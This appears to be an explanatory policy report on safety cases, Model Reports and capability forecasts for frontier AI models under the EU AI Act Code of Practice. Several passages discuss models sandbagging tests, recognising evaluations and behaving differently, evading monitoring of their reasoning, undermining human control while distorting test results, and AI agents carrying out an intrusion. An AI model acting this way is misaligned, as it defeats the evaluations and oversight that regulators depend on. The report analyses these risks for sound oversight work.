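Usually, the developer writes the safety case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker such as a board or regulator relies on it. Good practice is to start writing it while designing the system and keep it current until the system goes out of service. A developer that starts only after training may find that it needed a safeguard it can no longer build in, such as a filter on the training data.

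### A worked inability argument

The template by Goemans and colleagues, who work at GovAI and the UK government's AI Safety Institute, covers cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. No test can settle a claim that broad, so the developer breaks it into narrower claims until each one can be tested.

This takes two kinds of step. In *decomposition*, the developer splits a claim into parts and must show that the parts cover the whole. In *substitution*, the developer replaces the claim with one about something similar that is easier to measure, and must show that the two are similar enough. Goemans and colleagues annotate the steps with *defeaters*, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

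The developer first divides cyber risk into conventional and novel attacks, which by definition cover every possible attack. It can't list attacks that nobody has thought of, so for novel attacks it argues that it would notice them and respond in time. Its evidence is its monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

The harm could still happen faster than the response. The company also has a strong financial incentive not to withdraw its product, and it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

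For conventional attacks, the developer describes scenarios that combine an attacker, a method and a target. It concentrates on those that require the least skill, reasoning that a model that can't enable simple attacks is unlikely to enable sophisticated ones. In one scenario, a technical non-expert looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer claims that the model can't raise this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice". This claim can be true even if the model gives the attacker some help.

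The list of scenarios may be incomplete because governments keep some attack methods secret. Goemans and colleagues suggest working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce that risk. The focus on simple attacks is also open to doubt, since tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for AI models.

The developer can't let volunteers attack a real power grid, so it uses capture-the-flag challenges instead, in which the solver has to find a hidden string of text in a computer system. One set tests whether the solver can find vulnerabilities, and another tests whether the solver can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer measures how people at each level perform with only an internet search.

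Suppose the discovery set has 100 challenges, of which non-experts solve 12 and apprentices solve 40. The claim is now that non-experts who use the model will solve fewer than 40.

The testers might have picked challenges that the model is bad at because of commercial pressure. The challenges might also miss what happens when an attacker combines several skills. Volunteers in a study may be less determined than real criminals, which would make the scores of both the assisted non-experts and the apprentices too low. These two errors would partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

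The developer decides how people would use the model. Some would chat with it, while a more technical attacker could build an agent that uses the model to work through the challenges with little help. The developer tests both, because an agent may do better than a person in a chat window. Suppose non-experts who chat with the model solve 25 challenges and the agent solves 31. Both results are below 40, and independent reviewers find no errors in them.

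**From the result to the model's real ability.** The last claim is that the testers brought out everything the model can do. The most demanding standard requires testers to try many prompts, give the model tools, and train it further on solved tasks, until no avoidable failures remain and more effort brings little improvement. Even then, other people may know better, unpublished techniques, and a state may have a private database of vulnerabilities to train the model on.

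Goemans and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for this. If the developer lowers its threshold from 40 to 30, the agent's score of 31 exceeds it and the argument fails.

The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Training the model further on solved tasks should reveal most hidden ability, but the examples may not suit the way the model solves problems. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be able to sandbag.

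The conclusion depends on at least six supporting claims:

1. the scenarios cover the easiest dangerous attacks;
2. the challenges resemble real attacks;
3. the human baselines are accurate;
4. the tests cover the ways in which attackers would use the model;
5. the results contain no serious errors;
6. the testers brought out the model's full ability.

If the developer is 95% sure of each of the six claims, and the claims are independent, the probability that all six are true is 0.95^6, or about 74%. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as simply true or false, but they suggest that developers could assign probabilities to the claims and carry them through the whole argument. A reader could then see which claim needs the most work.

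The template has a gap that events have since made more important. It covers the decision to deploy a model and the risk that the model helps human attackers. Goemans and colleagues left attacks by a model acting on its own for later research because such attacks seemed speculative. The intrusion at Hugging Face fell outside the template on both counts, because AI agents carried out the attack and one of the models was unreleased. A developer could have completed every step for that model without considering this kind of attack.

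Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. Buhl and colleagues expected this in 2024 and warned that the methods for making the alternative arguments were much weaker. A developer can hardly argue that a model like Astra, which OpenAI suspected in August 2026 had reached its highest cyber threshold, is no use to a novice. The developer has to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the model behaves well, and evidence for either claim is harder to produce.

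### What a signatory puts in the Model Report

Under Measure 7.1, a signatory describes the model's design, training and abilities, and how it differs from the company's other models. The signatory also describes the versions it will release and how people use the model or probably will. This includes any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. These uses matter because a flawed model could pass its flaws on to models it helps develop, or fail to detect them in models it oversees or tests.

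The signatory also specifies which principles the model should follow, how the model should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics the model should refuse to help with. The signatory must include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything.

Most of the evidence comes under Measure 7.3. The signatory explains how it identified the risks, what scenarios it considered, and how likely and how severe it estimates the harm to be. Under the text by Samwald and colleagues, these estimates can be numbers or labels such as "moderate". The signatory must also compare the risk when its protections are in place with the risk when testers have brought out everything the model can do, which gives the AI Office an idea of how much depends on the protections.

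The signatory must provide all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks. It must explain how it ran and scored the tests, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities and, where applicable, how the scores compare with human scores. The Model Report must also describe the access and resources that internal and external testers had, which matters because a low score is weak evidence if the testers had only two days and no tools.

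For each relevant evaluation, the signatory attaches at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection prevents the company from choosing flattering examples, but five samples can easily miss a problem. Suppose a tool crashed in a tenth of the test runs, making the model look weaker than it is. Five random samples would have about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of including at least one of those runs, while 30 would have about a 96% chance. The AI Office may ask for more samples, for example if an official suspects a problem. The signatory must also attach any other runs that are important for understanding a risk.

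The next items are the protections and their limits. For example, Samwald and colleagues write that training a model on samples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to detect. For security, the signatory describes which attackers it wants to keep out and how its measures do so. If it departs from a security measure listed in the Code, it must justify the alternative.

Under Measure 7.4, the signatory's Model Report includes any available reports by independent evaluators and security reviewers, who keep control over the publication of their findings. The signatory doesn't have to endorse these reports, so they can contradict the Model Report's main conclusion. If no independent evaluator assessed the model, the signatory must show that it met the Code's conditions for not using one.

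Measure 7.5 concerns changes that affect more than one model. For example, a company might have discovered a new way to improve capabilities, or a technique that makes it easier to spread training over many locations. Its model's written reasoning might also have become harder for humans to read, which would weaken any protection that relies on reading it. The AI Office can use this information to judge whether methods that worked for earlier models still work.

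Smaller companies may provide less detail. A signatory may also cover several models in one Model Report if readers couldn't understand its risk assessment of one model without information about the others.

### How close Measure 7.2 comes to a safety case

Measure 7.2 requires the argument itself, which consists of a "detailed justification" with its safety margins, the conditions under which the justification would fail, and an account of the decision to proceed, including any influence from outsiders. A signatory has to submit this part without delay, even if it is allowed to deliver the full Model Report late.

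The resemblance to a safety case is probably not a coincidence. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Safety cases for frontier AI*, was also a vice-chair of one of the working groups for the Code. Every main part of a safety case has some counterpart in the Code, but signatories may leave out the links between these parts.

| Part of a safety case | Where a signatory provides it | What the Code leaves open |
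|---|---|---|
| Scope | Measure 7.1 (versions and expected use); Measure 7.3 (assumptions about use) | Whether the justification has an expiry date |
| Objective | Acceptance criteria in the Framework | How much risk is acceptable |
| Arguments | Measure 7.2(1) | Whether to break the main claim into smaller ones |
| Evidence | Measures 7.3 and 7.4 | Which evidence supports which claim |
| Defeaters | Measure 7.2(2); limits of the protections in Measure 7.3 | Whether to list the doubts about each step |

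The last row shows the most important difference. Measure 7.2(2) covers conditions that would make a sound justification fail later, such as the publication of a tool that made the model much better at hacking. Many defeaters in the cyber template are flaws that would make the justification unsound from the start, such as unrepresentative test challenges. A signatory has to allow for errors of this kind in its safety margin and explain its assumptions about how people will use the model, but it doesn't have to explain how each step of its argument might be wrong.

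Suppose a company writes that its model scored well below the relevant tier in every cyber test, that it added a margin of 30%, and that the risk is therefore acceptable. The company has given no reason to think that the tests represent real attacks, which is the claim most likely to be false. The AI Office could reasonably reply that the justification isn't "detailed" and demand the missing steps on that ground, but the company can object that the Code never told it to set them out.

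Leaving the form open makes sense because researchers haven't agreed on how to write a safety case for a frontier model. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered a complete one infeasible. With a compulsory format, companies might have produced neat diagrams with little substance. But the open form makes it harder for the AI Office to compare companies, and officials may have to reconstruct each argument before they can check it.

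### What developers do in practice

The most detailed recent proposal from a developer concerns training, which comes before the Model Report. On 28 September 2026, two months after the intrusion at Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Under the proposal, developers would have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

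The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, isolates it and monitors it. The journalist 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

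Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If the company discovers something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, it immediately activates a plan to pause all affected runs. The senior leader in charge of a run is personally accountable for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews.

These rules are stricter than Measure 7.2 in some ways, since the Code requires neither a dissent report nor several separate vetoes. They also apply to a different stage. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment inside or outside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly for the AI Act, mainly covers models it has already deployed externally.

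A training safety case therefore isn't a Model Report, but a signatory could use the safety case, the dissent and the leaders' decisions in its Model Report to explain why it went ahead with development. The Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. By then the training run is usually over, so it is too late for a veto to help.

By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had gone further by introducing safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and again before release. It also admitted that these requirements slow its releases. This is OpenAI's own account, and readers can't judge from it how strong the arguments in the new safety cases are.

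Anthropic's closest equivalent to a safety case is a risk report. Its report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 covered one type of risk from one model. To turn such a report into a full safety case for release, a company would need similar arguments for cyberattacks, biological weapons and every other major risk. It would also have to show that no major risk is missing and that the combined risk is acceptable. In 2024, Anthropic had already published three sketches of components of safety cases for more capable models.

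OpenAI's leaders have also proposed requiring every company to make such an argument. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to exceed a set capability limit. For the first limit, companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor what their models do. The proposal doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

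The limits would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. If a safety case used these scores, the reviewer would have to trust the developer about whether a model had reached the limit at which the developer's obligations begin.

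### Objections to safety cases

People who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead, so they start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it. The classic example comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's British review (2009) of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Buhl and colleagues cite the review among the evidence that errors and confirmation bias can badly affect safety cases when no capable body reviews them. The danger may be greater in AI, because a company can spend a great deal of money on a model before anyone completes the argument for releasing it.

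One remedy is to pay someone to argue the opposite. OpenAI's dissent report does this, but its author works for the company and may be reluctant to delay a flagship model. Buhl and colleagues mention a more independent version, in which a third party gives the regulator a "risk case" explaining why the system might be dangerous. The Code comes closest to this with the outside reports under Measure 7.4. But these usually contain evaluation results, and an evaluator can run every test correctly without asking whether the results support the company's argument.

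A second objection is that the evidence may be misleading. Testers can miss an ability, and a model can recognise a test and behave differently. The Code's glossary counts detecting an evaluation and underperforming as deception. OpenAI now advises developers to track whether their models recognise tests and to set limits beyond which work can't continue. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI also doesn't want automated graders to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, in case the model learns to evade monitoring of it.

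This problem is severe for inability arguments. A low score is useful evidence only if a dangerous model would be less likely than a harmless one to get it. Suppose a harmless model falls below the threshold in 95% of tests, and a dangerous model that hides its abilities does so just as often. A low score then gives the reviewer no evidence that the model is harmless, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

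Buhl and colleagues expect that developers will increasingly need evidence from a model's internals or training to show why it behaves as it does. In 2024 developers didn't yet understand their models well enough to provide that evidence. Until they do, a safety case for a model that might recognise when it is being tested should probably not rely mainly on its behaviour in tests.

Other critics doubt that safety cases work even in older industries. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence either way, partly because the relevant accidents are so rare. Most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but they have invested in the method. The argument for using them in AI rests on a comparison with the alternatives. A regulator can find a weak step more easily in an explicit argument than in a set of test results.

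Reviewing a safety case takes more work than checking whether a company followed a rule, because every argument is different. Reviewers need to understand both frontier models and risk assessment, and they need access to the model to repeat important tests. Many people with these skills work for the developers, and Buhl and colleagues note that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract them.

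They suggest that review bodies start by giving advice and take on decisions as they gain experience. In the meantime, outside experts could repeat selected tests or review whole safety cases. As researchers understand a particular risk better, regulators could turn the best practices from earlier safety cases into fixed rules for models of similar capability. Their reviewers would then have more time for the newest models.

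## What does a capability forecast contain, and how reliable is it?

Some protections take longer to build than the model they are meant for, so a developer needs to know roughly when it will have a more dangerous model. A good capability forecast names an ability that a test can detect, attaches probabilities to dates, and states its assumptions, so that a reader can later check its accuracy.

The EU doesn't require a separate forecast report, so a regulator has to look for the parts of a forecast in the Framework, the Model Report and the notice that every provider must send under Article 52 of the Act.

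### The parts that EU rules require

| Part | How far it looks ahead | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline estimates in the Framework, Measure 1.1(2)(c) | Until the next tier, however distant | When the company expects to have a model beyond its highest tier so far |
| Framework assessment, Measure 1.3 | 12 months | Whether the company's processes suit the way it expects to develop, release and use models |
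| Development outlook in the Model Report, Measure 7.3(4) | Six months for techniques and assets | How the company will develop the model further, and how future models may differ |
| Changes in the risk landscape in the Model Report, Measure 7.5 | No set period | Discoveries that could make older predictions wrong |
| Notice under Article 52 of the Act | Until the model meets the criterion | That a model meets the criterion for systemic risk, or will meet it |

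Only the timeline estimates have to cover when a more dangerous capability will arrive. In the text by Samwald and colleagues, the relevant date is when the signatory will "have" a model with that capability, so a model kept in-house counts too. A signatory needs a separate estimate for each risk with tiers, so at least four. It may use surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other providers. Ranges and probability distributions are optional, so a company could apparently give a single date if it explained the uncertainty around it.

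The six-month outlook covers development methods more than dates. A signatory must include any plans to use other AI models to develop the model it is reporting on. These plans are useful to know because AI that speeds up research could make progress faster than past trends suggest. A regulator who learns of a more efficient architecture under Measure 7.5 should likewise trust older extrapolations less.

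The Article 52 notice is probably the easiest part to get right, because a company plans its training compute in advance. But the AI Office can learn little about danger from it, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The notice also doesn't include an estimate of when either model will reach a tier.

The Code also covers the evidence behind a forecast. Measure 3.1(6) lists forecasting general trends, such as those in algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy use, as one example of how to gather information about a risk, so a signatory can choose other methods. Measure 3.5, by contrast, requires a signatory to make its best efforts to collect information for its timeline estimates by monitoring models after release. Monitoring may show, for instance, that users have built tools that get more out of a model than the company's own testers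 did, which would mean the next tier is closer than the company thought.

### Trends, scaling laws and expert judgement

The simplest way to forecast a capability is to plot test results against time and extend the line. This works badly for tests scored as a percentage, because the line flattens as scores approach 100%. Task length has no such limit. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. When the horizon doubles at regular intervals, a developer can count the doublings left before a model reaches a threshold.

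Scaling laws relate performance to resources instead of dates. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes the central finding as a power law between performance and training compute. In its usual form, a model's prediction error equals a × C^(−b), where C is compute and researchers estimate the constants a and b from earlier models. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A company that knows how much compute it will have next year can estimate the error of next year's model.

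Predicting a particular ability from that error is much harder. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). At 98% per step, it succeeds in about 67%. A modest improvement in the average can therefore greatly increase the dangerous ability, and a company that tracked only the average could miss the increase.

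Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that predicting capability from scaling laws is "still elusive" and propose a variant that starts from benchmark results. The developer runs many models on varied benchmarks and uses principal component analysis to combine the correlated scores into a few underlying ones. In the research the proposal builds on, three such scores explained 97% of the differences in capabilities between models, and the resulting measure rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

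Hobbhahn and colleagues designed this method to determine whether a model counts as one of the most advanced under the Act, not to predict when a company will reach a tier. It could still supply one step of a forecast, by estimating general capability from planned compute. The developer would then have to link general capability to a specific danger, and the choice of benchmarks is critical to making that link. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that coding benchmarks wouldn't help assess a model's biological capabilities. They also recommend updating the benchmarks, thresholds and reference models every six months and guarding against developers who deliberately underperform on the benchmarks.

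A developer can use expert elicitation where no good series of measurements exists. The developer asks people with relevant knowledge for probabilities, often asks them to explain and reconsider their answers, and combines the results, for example by taking the median. Measure 3.1 also lists expert panels as a source of information.

Forecasts for some capability tiers may rest on sparse or unreliable evidence. An older version of METR's template sets a tier for models whose guidance makes non-experts significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon. Testing this properly requires studies with people, which are slow and expensive, so a company may have only two or three results to draw a trend from. Another tier covers models that can undermine human control while evading detection. A model close to that tier might also be able to distort the test results behind the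 company's forecast.

### How long until a 160-hour tier?

Suppose a company's next cyber tier starts at challenges that take a skilled person 160 hours, or four working weeks. Its best model succeeds half the time on challenges that take 12 hours. After n doublings, that length will be 12 × 2^n hours. Reaching the tier therefore takes log2(160 ÷ 12), or about 3.7, doublings.

| Assumed doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Time to the tier |
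|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), for models since 2024 | About 11 months |
| Four months | Later readings by Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute | About 15 months |
| 207 days | Close to METR's average since 2019 | About 25 months |

The shortest and longest estimates are 14 months apart, and the company could defend either. Forecasters who think progress has permanently sped up will use the recent data, while those who think the last two years were unusual will use the whole series.

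An error in the starting point matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, and the correction lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to 20%. If the company's 12-hour figure should have been 9.6 hours, the forecast would have to include about another third of a doubling, which adds a little over a month at the four-month rate.

The doubling time can also change. If AI speeds up research so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, the company reaches the tier in 13 months instead of 15. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 17 months. A company that plans to rely heavily on AI in its research should say in its forecast whether it has allowed for such changes.

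To turn the table into a forecast, the company has to say how likely it thinks each rate is. If it gives the fastest 30%, the middle one 50% and the slowest 20%, its forecast is a 30% chance of reaching the tier within a year and an 80% chance within a year and a half. This is crude, since the true rate could differ from all three, but the AI Office learns more from it than from "about 15 months".

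The early dates matter most for planning. Suppose the tier requires a security upgrade before training begins, the upgrade takes nine months, and training takes four. At the fastest rate the model is ready in month 11, so training starts in month 7, and the upgrade will be two months late even if work starts today. At the four-month rate, the company has two months to spare. If it plans around the middle estimate, it accepts a 30% chance of training the model without the security its Framework requires.

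### Why success at 50% doesn't measure danger

A model that succeeds half the time can be very dangerous if the attacker can fail without consequences. If attempts are independent, three give an 87.5% chance of at least one success, and a criminal can try many targets. The same success rate is much less dangerous when a single visible mistake alerts the defenders.

The forecast date also depends on the required reliability. Suppose the same model can complete only 2.4-hour challenges when it has to succeed 80% of the time, a fifth of its horizon at 50%. On the same trend of one doubling every four months, it would need about 6.1 doublings to reach 160 hours at 80% reliability, which would take 24 months instead of 15.

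The August 2025 version of METR's template describes the lower cyber tier as the ability to carry out damaging attacks autonomously at no more than the cost of human experts, but its eight-hour test doesn't measure cost. A model that solved the challenges at ten times the cost of a human would pass the threshold without fitting the description. Because prices tend to fall, a good forecast would estimate when the attack becomes affordable as well as when it becomes possible.

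Test challenges also have a known solution, and usually nobody is defending the system. METR warns in its older template that scores on its example cyber benchmarks do not map clearly to the capacity for real-world harm. A forecast therefore predicts when a model will pass a test. The danger may come later, if real networks are harder than the challenges, or earlier, if the model can greatly help human attackers before it can work alone.

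### The limits of METR's measurements

METR's task suite has become too easy for the best models. In May 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours and said that measurements above that level are unreliable with its current tasks.

A company at 12 hours would pass that ceiling within two months at the four-month doubling rate. Only 0.4 of the 3.7 doublings needed to reach the 160-hour tier fall within the range that METR can measure well. The other 3.3 depend on the trend continuing beyond that range, where nobody has checked it.

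The company could build longer tasks of its own, but it would need to know how long they take people. If three experts attempted each of 50 tasks that take 160 hours, the company would have to pay for 24,000 hours of work, or about 13 years for one person working full time. It would have to repeat some of that work if the tasks leaked into training data. Defining the tier through several shorter skills an attacker would need is cheaper, but it again leaves open whether a model can combine them.

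The ceiling makes forecasts hard to verify as well as to make. If a company predicts that its model will pass 160 hours in month 15, it may not be able to tell whether it was right when that month comes.

### How accurate have expert panels been?

The best-known record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make and combine forecasts. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record on other questions, made predictions about AI progress and many other topics. In 2025 the Institute compared their predictions with what had happened.

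Both groups had expected slower progress. The Institute looked at three benchmarks (competition mathematics, exam questions and comprehension of long texts) and at gold-medal performance in the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
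| Long-text comprehension (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median expert had expected this in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2035.

The same general progress in language models raised all four scores, so the outcomes are closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones. But the mistake doesn't seem to have been a one-off. In 2026 the Institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median member of its newer expert panel was still substantially underestimating progress.

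Someone could correct for this by moving every expert forecast earlier, but it is unclear by how much. The panels underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise, and those scores can rise faster than a model's usefulness to a real attacker. An expert who was wrong about mathematics tests may still be right about when a model will be able to shut down a power grid.

A signatory also has an easier task than these panels did, because it forecasts its own models and knows its budget, research plans and the early results of its next training run. That should give it a large advantage over six months, but the advantage probably shrinks over two years because the company can't know which research ideas will work. Outsiders can hardly test this, because companies' tier estimates are recent and the public may never see the full versions.

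### The proposal for a pooled industry forecast

The Signatory Taskforce discussed forecasting at its third meeting, on 27 March 2026, where the Forecasting Research Institute and other organisations presented methods. Each company would make its own forecasts, perhaps twice a year, and these would be pooled and anonymised to produce an industry-wide estimate. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the pooled forecasts could then inform companies' risk assessments, and that participants expected further work on the methods.

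The AI Office doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal since. The fourth meeting, on 17 July, dealt with other parts of the Code, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. In September the European Commission's page about the Code still listed no common forecasting method. Each signatory therefore has to choose its own method, although it may use joint estimates if it can find or organise them.

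At the July meeting, the AI Office explained how companies can analyse the use of released models as part of their monitoring. This analysis could also give companies better evidence for the timelines in their forecasts.

"Marginal-risk" clauses cover the case of competitors releasing unsafe models first. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office would allow such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, and that merely pointing to competitors isn't enough. A pooled forecast that rivals will cross the tier within months would be even weaker evidence, because it concerns models that don't yet exist.

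Pooling forecasts has clear benefits for accuracy. Suppose five companies expect to reach a comparable tier in 8, 11, 14, 15 and 30 months, so the median is 14. The company that said 30 would see that it is far from the others and might look for a reason. Because companies define their own tiers, the organisers would have to ask everyone about the same ability, such as solving 160-hour cyber challenges, instead of "your next tier".

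A median can also hide the earliest date, which is what a regulator most needs to know. In this example the median is 14 months, but the first dangerous model arrives in eight. The AI Office should therefore not use a pooled forecast in place of the estimates in each Framework.

### Secrecy, competition law and biased estimates

An estimate of when a company will have a much stronger model can reveal its research progress and launch plans. A leak could help rivals or move share prices. The Code offers some protection, since the AI Office must treat what it receives as confidential under Article 78 of the Act. The six-month outlook only has to be "high-level". Samwald and colleagues state that information about future developments is subject to change, so a company that changes its plans has not broken a promise. Timeline estimates can be ranges, which reveal less than a date on a product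 roadmap.

This answer seems sufficient for forecasts that go only to the AI Office. Sharing them with other companies is riskier, because EU competition law restricts the exchange of commercially sensitive plans between competitors. The Code allows signatories to use estimates produced with other providers, but a voluntary code can't exempt them from that law. An independent organisation could collect each company's figures and return only a summary, so that no company sees another's.

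With few participants, even a summary can reveal a lot about individual answers. If three companies take part and the organiser publishes an average of 12 months, a company that submitted nine months can work out that the other two averaged 13.5. With only two participants, it could work out its rival's exact answer. The organiser could require a minimum number of participants or publish only rounded medians, but there are only a handful of companies at the frontier, and their answers matter most and are easiest to identify.

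Incentives to skew the forecast are a harder problem. Under Measure 4.2, a company that forecasts reaching a new tier in three months may have to pay for more protection now, while one that forecasts reaching it in a year can more easily argue for waiting. A company that is raising money may instead want its next model to seem close. The AI Office could compare the Framework with what the company tells investors and ask about any differences.

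Pooling limits the effect of one biased answer. If the company that expects eight months reports 20, the median in the example rises only from 14 to 15 months, while the average rises from 15.6 to 18. But if all the companies gain from later dates, they may all report later dates than they expect, which would make the median too late as well.

Providers can also avoid scrutiny by giving wide ranges. A forecast of "between six months and five years" protects commercial secrets and will very probably be correct, but nobody can plan a security upgrade around it. The AI Office could ask for probabilities at fixed dates, such as six, 12 and 24 months ahead. Because the Code requires providers to justify each estimate, the Office could also ask why the range isn't narrower.

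Fixed dates would also make it possible to check forecasts against outcomes. Suppose a company says ten times that it has a 10% chance of passing a threshold within six months, and it passes four times. If the ten cases were independent, an honest and well-calibrated forecaster would see four or more passes only about 1.3% of the time. In practice the cases would be related, because one breakthrough can affect several risks at once. Ten forecasts could also take years to collect.

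The Code doesn't require signatories to publish or even calculate such a score. But their safety margins must allow for how accurate similar assessments have been, so the AI Office could reasonably argue that a company whose models repeatedly reach capabilities earlier than it forecast should leave a larger margin below its next tier.

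## When must the documents be updated, and who receives them?

A signatory sends the AI Office its Framework shortly before a release at the latest, and its Model Report normally by the day of release. "Release" here means placing a model on the EU market. After that, some updates are due on fixed dates, and others are due when something weakens the company's reasoning. The table gives the deadlines in the text by Samwald and colleagues.

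| Step | Deadline | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Company confirms its Framework | Within four weeks of the Article 52 notice, and at least two weeks before release | 1.1 |
| AI Office gets the Framework or an update | Within five business days of confirmation | 1.4 |
| Company assesses its Framework | Every 12 months from release, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the Framework | 1.3 |
| AI Office gets the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if an interim report comes first | 7.7 |
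| Company updates the Model Report | Within a reasonable time once something undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models | 7.6 |
| AI Office gets the updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirmation | 7.7 |

For companies that haven't signed the Code, the Act sets a two-week deadline for the Article 52 notice but no deadlines for policies or safety arguments.

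### The Framework before and after release

The timetable starts with the notice, which a company must give within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the compute threshold. That can be long before the model exists. According to *Recital 112*, the Act's own explanation as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, early notice matters especially for the compute threshold because developers plan training carefully and allocate computing power in advance. A company may therefore need a confirmed Framework while the model is still in training.

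The two-week limit before release matters when a company sends its notice late. If the notice goes out three weeks before the planned release, the four-week deadline would fall a week after the release, so the company has to confirm its Framework within one week instead. If it then takes the full five business days to send the Framework, the AI Office has about a week to read it before the release.

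After release, the company must carry out an assessment before the annual one is due if its protections are becoming much less effective, or if it plans to change how it develops models in a way that could foreseeably make a risk unacceptable. Serious incidents and near misses can also require an early assessment.

As part of the assessment, the company must record each time it has failed to follow the Framework since the previous assessment, and why. If a failure could happen again, the company must write a plan to prevent it. It then makes any necessary changes to the Framework without undue delay and explains them in the changelog.

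The AI Office doesn't automatically receive this assessment, because Measure 1.4 covers only the Framework and its updates. A company that broke its own rules but saw no need to change its Framework would not have to send anything new. Officials would have to ask for the assessment. Measure 10.1 helps because it requires signatories to track their key decisions on systemic risk and supply that information on request.

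The 12 months run from the release of "the model", which is clear enough for a company that has only one. A company that releases a model every two months would have six overlapping deadlines a year. A sensible reading seems to be that one annual assessment covers every model, since the Framework applies to the whole company.

### Keeping the Model Report current

The AI Office doesn't have to approve a Model Report, so a company can file it and release the model on the same day. A nuclear regulator, by contrast, has to approve a safety case.

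A signatory may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers that the signatory is acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, with the justification from Measure 7.2 and the changes in the risk landscape from Measure 7.5. The test results and sample outputs can come later, so officials may have to wait up to three weeks to check the signatory's argument against the evidence, while the model is already in use. The signatory can't use the extra time to finish testing, because it must complete the full risk assessment before release.

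Once the model is out, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions that the company said would invalidate its justification has occurred;
- the model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially, or will;
- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different products;
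- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss;
- new developments show that the tests were misleading, or provide much better ones.

Several of these triggers can come from outside the company. If a university group finds a way to make models of this type twice as good at hacking, the company may have to reassess its model even though it changed nothing.

The company must update the report within "a reasonable amount of time", which the Code doesn't define. The rule is stricter when the company itself changes the model, for example by connecting it to new tools. If the change is material enough to require an update, the company must finish a new full assessment and the updated report before it offers the changed model on the market.

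The six-month rule applies to a company's own most capable models on the market, so a small developer's best model is covered even if larger companies have much stronger ones. Each six-monthly update also requires a full risk assessment, though the company may reuse any parts that are still appropriate. Like an updated Framework, the updated report needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the content changed. For example, a changelog entry could be "raised the cyber risk estimate from low to moderate because the model can now browse the web", but not just "revised cyber section".

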